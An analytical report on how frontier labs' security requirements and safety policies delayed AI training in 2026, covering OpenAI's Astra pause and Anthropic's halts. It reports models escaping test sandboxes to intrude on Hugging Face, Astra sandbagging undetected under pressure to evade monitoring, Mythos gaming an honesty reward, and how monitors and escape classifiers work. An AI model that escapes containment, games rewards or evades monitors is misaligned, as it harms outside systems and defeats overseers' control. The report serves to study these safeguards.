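A lab usually needs several upgrades. If it works on them in parallel, the overall wait is the longest of the separate waits. Suppose the 24-month upgrade is a building, and the lab also needs new access software that takes 5 months and has not been started. The software will be ready before the model reaches the threshold, so finishing it sooner does not bring the model forward. Extra security engineers shorten the wait only if they work on the upgrade that will be finished last.

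Labs do not know C, and this uncertainty makes the expected wait longer than a forecast based on C's average would suggest. Suppose the lab in the example thinks the model is equally likely to reach the threshold in 8 months or in 28. The upgrade will be ready in 18 months, so the lab would wait 10 months in the first case and not at all in the second, for an average of 5 months. A planner who used only the average time to the threshold, which is also 18 months, would expect no wait, because the late case would cancel out the early one.

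The task force's plan is, in effect, to do the slow work before anyone knows when the threshold will come. If only six months of work remain, a lab that sees the threshold coming at least six months ahead does not have to stop. Labs do not always get that much warning. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, it applied its stricter requirements immediately. C was zero, so affected work had to wait for the entire remaining upgrade.

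Public forecasts give a rough idea of how long a lab might have to wait for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues regard a lab close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. That would be between January 2027 and January 2028. If SL5 is not available until December 2028, the wait would be 11 to 23 months. Both dates could easily be wrong. The leading labs' published plans do not require SL5, so a lab could continue with weaker security instead of waiting.

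### Running costs

Security also takes up resources after it is in place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power models use as they work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If a likely breach of a critical boundary emerges, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

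The share of a lab's total computing power that monitoring takes depends on how much of its work the lab monitors. If monitored inference makes up 40% of the total, for example, monitoring takes 20% of that, or 8% of the total. If the share is 10%, monitoring takes 2%. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson described it as an internal research cost, so it probably leaves out the safeguards on customers' use.

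Monitoring can also delay a single project. If the project consists entirely of monitored inference and gets no extra chips, it takes 1.2 times as long, so 50 days of work becomes 60. Real training runs also use computing power to update the weights, which would make the delay shorter. Even a ten-day delay is short compared with a ten-month wait for a building.

Maintaining security also takes staff. Anthropic expected its 2025 security standard to require 5–10% of its employees, and in May 2025, 5.2% worked in security or related roles. The standard did not aim to stop attacks by a leading state, and Anthropic has not said what share of employees that would require.

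Much less is known about the loss in researchers' productivity. OpenAI has given no figure for the research time lost to its stricter standards. Anthropic reported that its stricter review of code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews. The loss is probably much greater at higher security levels. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and its experts' estimates of the harm varied widely.

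Researchers normally try an idea, look at the result and change a line of code. Inside a weight enclave, every change would have to be tested and signed before it could run. This would slow researchers who study a model's internal workings the most, because they need the weights themselves, while colleagues who only ask the model questions can work outside. Some safety research would therefore probably slow down more than research that makes models more capable.

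### Whether AI will do the security work

OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If this is right, security may improve as fast as the models do, and a shortage of security engineers will matter less. Much of the work suits AI. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can be billions of lines long, more than any human team could check closely. Models can search that code for flaws, rewrite insecure parts and test the lab's defences around the clock. OpenAI is already investing in automated tests of its defences. A lab can also use its strongest model to secure its own systems before anyone outside has access to the model.

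The same progress helps attackers, and Nevo thinks they may benefit first. An attacker can immediately use a new tool against existing flaws, while a defender has to evaluate the tool, get approval and then fix every important system without breaking any. A lab with full control of its software can avoid some of this delay, but it also depends on suppliers that may be slower to fix flaws.

AI also cannot do much to speed up construction, chip manufacturing or background checks. In the invented example, suppose the 18 months left on the upgrade consist of 10 months of software work and 8 months of construction, done one after the other. If AI does the software work five times as fast, the remaining time falls to 2 + 8 = 10 months and the forced wait falls from 10 months to 2. But if the same progress brings the threshold forward from 8 months away to 4, the wait rises to 6 months. If the lab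 had instead been doing both kinds of work in parallel, with construction taking the full 18 months, faster programming would not have shortened the wait.

Relying on models for security also gives attackers a new target. The SL5 draft warns of code written to deceive the AI systems that review it, and a model deceived this way could approve flawed code across the whole lab. A misaligned model might leave a flaw on purpose. Checking the models' work also takes time, so a lab that needs people to do all the checking will get only part of the speed-up it hopes for.

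## The rules that tie a model's abilities to security requirements

Weak security delays a model only if the lab has a reason to wait. Labs set out their reasons in safety policies, which they write and largely enforce themselves. Under these policies, the lab tests the model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that it has described in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab applies the safeguards its policy lists, or waits until they are ready.

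### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent. These are the thresholds for cybersecurity:

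| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits without human help; or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
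| What OpenAI must do | Have security controls that meet its High standard; add misuse safeguards before outside release; add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use; contribute to better cyberdefence | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI can keep training a model at the High capability level as long as its security controls are good enough. It needs other safeguards only when it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

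OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, with the strongest settings and best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as testing by human experts. It also reviews a second report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

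In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Six months was too little time for the slowest security upgrades.

### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra on August 7 but did not conclude that the model was Critical until September 1. The framework supports acting early, because it calls for extreme caution with any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after testing. A score below the threshold therefore does not prove that the model is below it.

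Reaching a firm answer takes time, partly because tests become less useful as they age. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits for known flaws. But a model can score well on such a test if it saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test.

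The argument for applying the stricter controls before knowing whether a model is Critical is that leaving a Critical model under the weaker controls would do more harm than applying the stricter ones. If it would do 20 times as much harm on average (an invented ratio), the stricter controls are worth applying once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1 in 20. Showing that the model is probably below the Critical threshold would therefore not be enough to avoid them.

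Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and Anthropic observed that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

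### Anthropic's original promise

ASL-3 came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards required for models that reached certain thresholds. Anthropic originally promised to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the promise covered both development and deployment. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about future models.

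ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, regardless of the models' hacking ability. The security half of the standard aimed to protect model weights from most attackers. It did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

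Anthropic narrowed this standard in the same month it took effect. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor. AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises the labs' safety policies, presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. The exclusion matters because an outside attacker who takes over an insider's account gains that insider's access.

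### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For a model that could automate AI research, for instance, the industry list includes security at roughly SL4, while Anthropic's own list includes research projects on extreme security, close monitoring of its internal AI development, and published reports on the risks.

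Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy originally defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay until it shows that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It must then at least match their precautions.

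Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one of its rivals is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Amodei explained the delay to January by saying that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, which suggests that it was using this freedom rather than obeying a rule.

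Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one lab might not make the world safer. If careful labs stop while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models came out before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the uncertain results weakened its case for action.

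It also feared that one company alone could not achieve some of the later safeguards, such as SL5. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Critics saw a retreat under competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to tying the company "to the mast". The mast comparison is also an argument against the rewrite. Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected to be tempted later, and a promise to pause is likewise most useful when a lab is most tempted to break it.

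The old promise was less firm than the coverage implied, however, because the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. AI Lab Watch quoted that clause before Anthropic rewrote the policy and predicted that labs would probably abandon costly security plans. It also asked labs to state what security they would want if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short. The new policy does much of this by requiring Anthropic to publish reports on the gap between its own practice and its industry list. But AI Lab Watch considers even SL4 very inadequate for AI that greatly speeds up research.

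Another weakness is that none of the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers hacking. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic judged in April that its Mythos model was a target for well-resourced attackers. However, a model's ability to find zero-days does not by itself trigger a security requirement under this table, although it would at OpenAI.

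### Anthropic's dated goals

In place of fixed requirements for future models, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals with target dates. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. These are its goals for security and safeguards, as Anthropic reported on them on October 19, 2026:

| Goal | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build a prototype research environment with extreme security | May 15, later moved to September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved |
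| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 2026 | Achieved |
| Find flaws in misuse safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Achieved early |
| Investigate misuse automatically, starting with possible cyberattacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them | January 1, 2027 | Open |
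| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with data centre and platform security added |

Anthropic postponed the first goal to move staff to the last one, which it thought would do more for safety. That was sensible, but it shows that the two goals need the same staff. The prototype environment let researchers measure how much productivity they would lose under extreme security, but Anthropic mostly left out the matching physical protection.

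The prototype is also relevant to whether a lab can work on isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future, though running finished models there is much easier than developing new ones.

The third goal is the best-documented success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with people competing for rewards. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while people took weeks or months. The result concerns biological misuse, so it provides little evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

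Anthropic may meet its broadest security goal too late. It thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the security improvements in that goal are not due until July 1, 2027. If such a model arrived in January and Anthropic finished the improvements on the due date, the model would exist for about six months before they were all in place. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time it has such a model, but it has not promised to wait for the rest.

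### Google DeepMind and the timing of each lab's duties

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each of several capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". According to AI Lab Watch's summary of the 2025 version, the framework recommends SL4 at the point where people are largely out of the loop in AI research, and SL3 slightly before it. DeepMind described these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other labs did the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy moved towards this position. By using RAND's levels, DeepMind indicates which attackers its security should stop. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's High standard does not specify which attackers are in scope, and says that its themes sound like SL2 or slightly better.

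Of the three labs, OpenAI has the most direct link between security and training. Its High threshold requires security controls during development, and its Critical threshold can stop development. Anthropic's old policy had a similar link, but the new one requires a delay only in the two situations described above. DeepMind bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do, so they could apply before release, but they do not oblige the company to stop training if the security is missing.

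The rules address release mainly through misuse safeguards. OpenAI requires these at High capability only before external deployment, which makes sense because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. A thief or a model that escapes its sandbox can do harm before release, so a policy that took effect only at release would miss both risks.

All three labs have also made some of their duties depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than DeepMind's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

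### How firmly the rules bind

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. That is consistent with the rule if the new controls were that standard. But the rule does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or get outside approval for it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company complied.

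In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Sixteen months later, 11 days after the announcement about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

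The Critical threshold may also be too high. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July did not include Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so the strictest rule did not cover the models involved in the company's most serious known containment failure. OpenAI had warned in its framework's section on the High level that a model able to get past sandboxes could undermine its control of every other risk. Yet at that level the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour only for large-scale internal deployment, which arguably does not include a test run.

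Each lab also decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make this decision. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. OpenAI had delayed Astra, and its own employees decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. This doesn't mean they were wrong, but they face the most pressure when finding the safeguards inadequate would be expensive for the company.

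Labs can also change the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some laws now require labs to publish such policies, but the labs still write most of the content. In 2026, for example, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological weapons. The February version covered a model that could significantly help a capable team. The July version required a model that could replace expertise that only a few specialists have. Anthropic says the new definition tracks the real danger better, which may be true, but it also looks harder for a model to meet.

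Rewriting can make rules stricter too. After the July incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement therefore applies below the Critical level, and it is easier to compare a model with an existing one than with an abstract description. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

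Even an honest lab with good rules depends on its tests, which may understate what a model can do, sometimes through ordinary error. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The experiment shows an ability rather than an inclination, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions in other tests. OpenAI's written remedies are to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to make a cautious estimate from the results that the model did not distort, but the second works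 only if the lab can identify those results.

### Whether fixed rules can work

The labs reply that detailed rules written years ahead turn out to be a poor fit. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, but they now run code and use computers. It found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it now prefers to specify what argument a lab should be able to make and which attackers its defences should stop.

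The history of the policy supports this reply. An early threshold concerned a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not need ASL-3 protection, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further study. The first policy also required a safety margin, so that testers would notice danger well before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic could not confidently predict that margin with its methods, and it had to test so often that teams rushed their evaluations and got worse results.

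These examples are good reasons not to fix the methods in advance, but they do not justify dropping the promise to wait. A lab could let its engineers choose the controls and still promise not to train a certain kind of model until it could stop SL4-class attackers. Anthropic's industry list has almost this form. Competition keeps Anthropic from adopting that list as its own, and a better-written rule would not solve that problem.

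## Training and testing halted to fix security

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 because their security was not good enough for the models they were building. Some of these halts followed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems without permission. Both companies disclosed such incidents in July. In August, Meta disclosed one that it attributed to a testing company's mistake, according to an article posted by the office of US Rep. Lieu (2026). Other halts did not follow an incident.

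### OpenAI in July and August

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face a week after it happened. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and its largest RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, which may be why nobody noticed the intrusion sooner.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters (large groups of linked computers) wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon opened a more limited and better protected way to run code. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time, letting some resume and changing others first. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks, while staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to find gaps, and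 extended the monitoring.

At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI's technical staff said the company was also testing more slowly while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Slower testing means a lab takes longer to learn how dangerous a new model is. That same week, evaluations of Astra were showing large gains in hacking ability. On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which a model can break into many well-protected systems unaided.

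OpenAI announced this the next day and stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It acted on the test results alone. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI reported no misbehaviour by the model.

Workloads could resume only after moving to a safer environment. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for all model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It rearranged its networks so that breaking out of one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might contain flaws and reduced standing access. By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing met these requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

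OpenAI also required more evidence that its models were aligned before its largest planned RL run could go ahead, and it gathered this from smaller training runs and tests. On August 28, it restarted a large frontier run, almost certainly the same one, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it had required.

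The largest run was therefore paused for longer than other RL training, which stopped for two weeks. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, so if the run stopped soon afterwards, it was paused for about four weeks or more. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused", but OpenAI's written accounts describe a halt to only certain training runs and workloads.

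TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that commercial pressure might cut the pause short. The large run restarted three weeks after the announcement about Astra. The date alone does not show whether OpenAI had done enough security work or had only waited as long as commercial pressure allowed. In September, an agent in training reached the live internet and OpenAI paused training again, which suggests that it had not done enough.

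### Anthropic from April to August

OpenAI's slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had already been giving up other work for security since April, but did not describe the effort in detail until August 31.

Anthropic's security team led the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on security and safeguards. Every team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

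Anthropic has not published these criteria, but it has listed some of the results. Fewer people and programs had standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. The computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it. Internal services had to verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic did not report any halt in training as part of this effort.

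It did, however, freeze changes to its training environments that same month, for a different reason. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

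By spring, automated checks were flagging more environments than people could keep up with. Engineers also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Configuration errors had caused the accidental training. While tracing these errors, engineers found other problems in code that had grown messy.

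The freeze on changes to the environments lasted about a month. Anthropic did not say whether training continued on the existing ones. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying software and set a common specification for rewards and environments, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from rewards a model could get by cheating to tasks that did not work. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

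The true share of faulty environments was probably higher than the roughly 10% Anthropic flagged. Human reviewers dismissed some correct automated warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training. Other faults were never detected. Anthropic has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning.

The spring effort largely overlooked testing, especially tests run by other organisations. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but usually only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. After the July incidents, it paused outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks.

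Anthropic restarted its own hacking tests after adding a classifier that detects when a model is trying to leave the test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation. Before outside testers could resume, they had to commit to checking their sandbox settings before every test, monitoring the model continuously and confirming that each task had a solution, because a model with an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

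Adding the same kind of classifier to RL was harder. Training rewards any behavior that succeeds, so a model could learn to avoid detection rather than stay inside its limits. Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce this risk. By August 31, most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a halt like OpenAI's. That statement seems incomplete at best, because Anthropic had paused part of its own RL training after the July incidents, according to its August 31 account. OpenAI's halt does seem to have been broader, since Anthropic stopped only the riskier environments.

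### The pretraining run moved to January

Anthropic's latest halt delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei said that the decision was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

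Delaying pretraining makes sense if the concern is theft. Partly trained weights exist from the first day of a run and become more valuable as it continues, so the protection has to be ready at the start. The case for delaying pretraining over alignment concerns is less obvious, because much alignment work takes place in later stages. But some of it begins in pretraining, and OpenAI counts changes to pretraining among the reasons that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor.

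Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Rojas quotes Amodei as expecting them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. The delay will last longer if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, but Anthropic has not said what would satisfy him.

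Several news reports confused this delay with a separate pause in releases. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was holding back the public release of its latest model and that the delay gave researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain. The separate pause covers the general release of new frontier models and lasts until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with that pause. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. None of these measures affects the models that Anthropic already sells.

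Amodei (2026) does not regard the delay as a step towards stopping AI development altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Weight security, containment or alignment

The labs' stated reasons for the halts divide roughly as follows:

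| Halt | Weight security | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL halt | Not stated | Main reason | Part |
| OpenAI's pause of Astra work from August 7 | Part | Main reason | Small part |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Small part | Main reason | Main reason |
| Anthropic's spring security effort | Main reason | Part | Not stated |
| Anthropic's freeze on environment changes | Not stated | Not stated | Main reason |
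| Anthropic's pauses after July | Not stated | Main reason | Small part |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Main reason | Not stated | Main reason |

Most of the halts that followed an incident were to fix containment. Weight security was a main reason for only two halts, both at Anthropic, and neither followed a known theft. This may have more to do with how easily each kind of failure is noticed than with how serious it is. If a model breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice and complain, but a theft of weights may leave no trace. A lab that acts only after incidents will therefore tend to fix containment before weight security.

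Anthropic's spring security effort aimed mainly to prevent theft, but it also improved containment by blocking outgoing traffic and reducing standing access.

A shortage of security capacity explains only part of the wait in both cases, because alignment also played a large part. More security engineers could have moved OpenAI's waiting workloads to safer environments sooner, but they could not have produced the evidence of alignment that OpenAI wanted for its largest run. That evidence had to come from experiments on models, and the results might have been bad. The same applies to the January case. Anthropic can plan when to finish a stronger system of access controls, but not when, or whether, it will find that its models are well aligned.

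Anthropic's freeze on environment changes is the weakest example of a security limit. It was mostly for quality control, and the company would have had reason to repair broken training tasks even if its models could not hack. It is included here because Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents.

### Whether the halts slowed progress

Both labs say they gave up a lot by halting work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

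Neither lab has published an estimate of how much progress it lost, but the available evidence suggests the loss was small compared with the overall speed of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. The spring freeze and the summer pauses both fell within that year. After the pauses, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

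Anthropic might still have moved even faster without the halts. Each week of delay also means more lost progress at the higher speed, because a lab working at twice its earlier pace does in six weeks what used to take twelve.

The effect on development also depends on who stops working on what. If all 150 product engineers spent two to three months on the spring effort, Anthropic gave up 25 to 38 engineer-years of other work, mostly on new product features. The November staff moves probably slow research more per person because they affected the teams that train and run the models.

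Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the pretraining delay with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI may develop. In the median result, dangerous abilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A six-week delay can have such a small effect because research continues in the meantime. Better methods found in December can go into the run that starts in January, so the delayed model may turn out better than it would have been. Amodei expects Anthropic to recover far less than the full six weeks, but this does not necessarily contradict Lifland's estimate. Amodei was probably thinking of when the next model will be ready, while Lifland was estimating when AI in general will reach certain dangerous abilities. The next model could be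 a month late without moving those dates much.

The delay also may not have changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because labs do not publish their training schedules. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had also been a listed company for eleven days when Amodei made the announcement, so a false statement would have carried legal risks. The staff moves are better evidence of a real sacrifice, since a lab would not need to move more than 100 people off model development just to follow its normal cycle.

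Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, although a newly listed company's share price can move for many reasons. A delay also hurts a lab less if its competitors are slowing down too. One commenter thought that safety problems in the autumn had also set OpenAI back by about six weeks, in which case Anthropic would lose little ground to its main rival.

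### Ordinary engineering failures

A sceptic could attribute most of these halts to routine security work that the labs had neglected while they grew quickly, rather than to how capable the models were. Anthropic admits that in the incidents it disclosed in July, it had relied on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment, and an outside evaluator got those settings wrong. OpenAI took a week to notice an intrusion by its own models. It later tested the safeguards that it had been using on its public products and found that they would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Many of the repairs were standard practice at well-run companies, such as keeping better logs and removing access that people no longer needed. On this view, the halts should end once the labs catch up on this work.

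This describes well how several of the incidents became possible, but it does not explain why the labs had to stop. A badly configured sandbox is a minor fault when the model inside it can only write text, but it becomes urgent when the model can find its own way into other systems and is willing to use it. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to its models' alignment.

OpenAI's decision of August 7 is the clearest evidence that a model's capability affects whether work on it is halted. Nothing had gone wrong with Astra, but OpenAI stopped work on it because of the capabilities it showed in tests. The company also required stricter controls for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, not just RL training and evaluations. Work could therefore be halted on one model but not on a less capable one running on the same infrastructure in the same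 month.

The two explanations are compatible. The security a lab needs depends on its model's abilities, and a lab that has neglected security has more work to do to reach that level. A lab with excellent routine security would have had shorter halts in 2026, but it would still have needed new protections for Astra.

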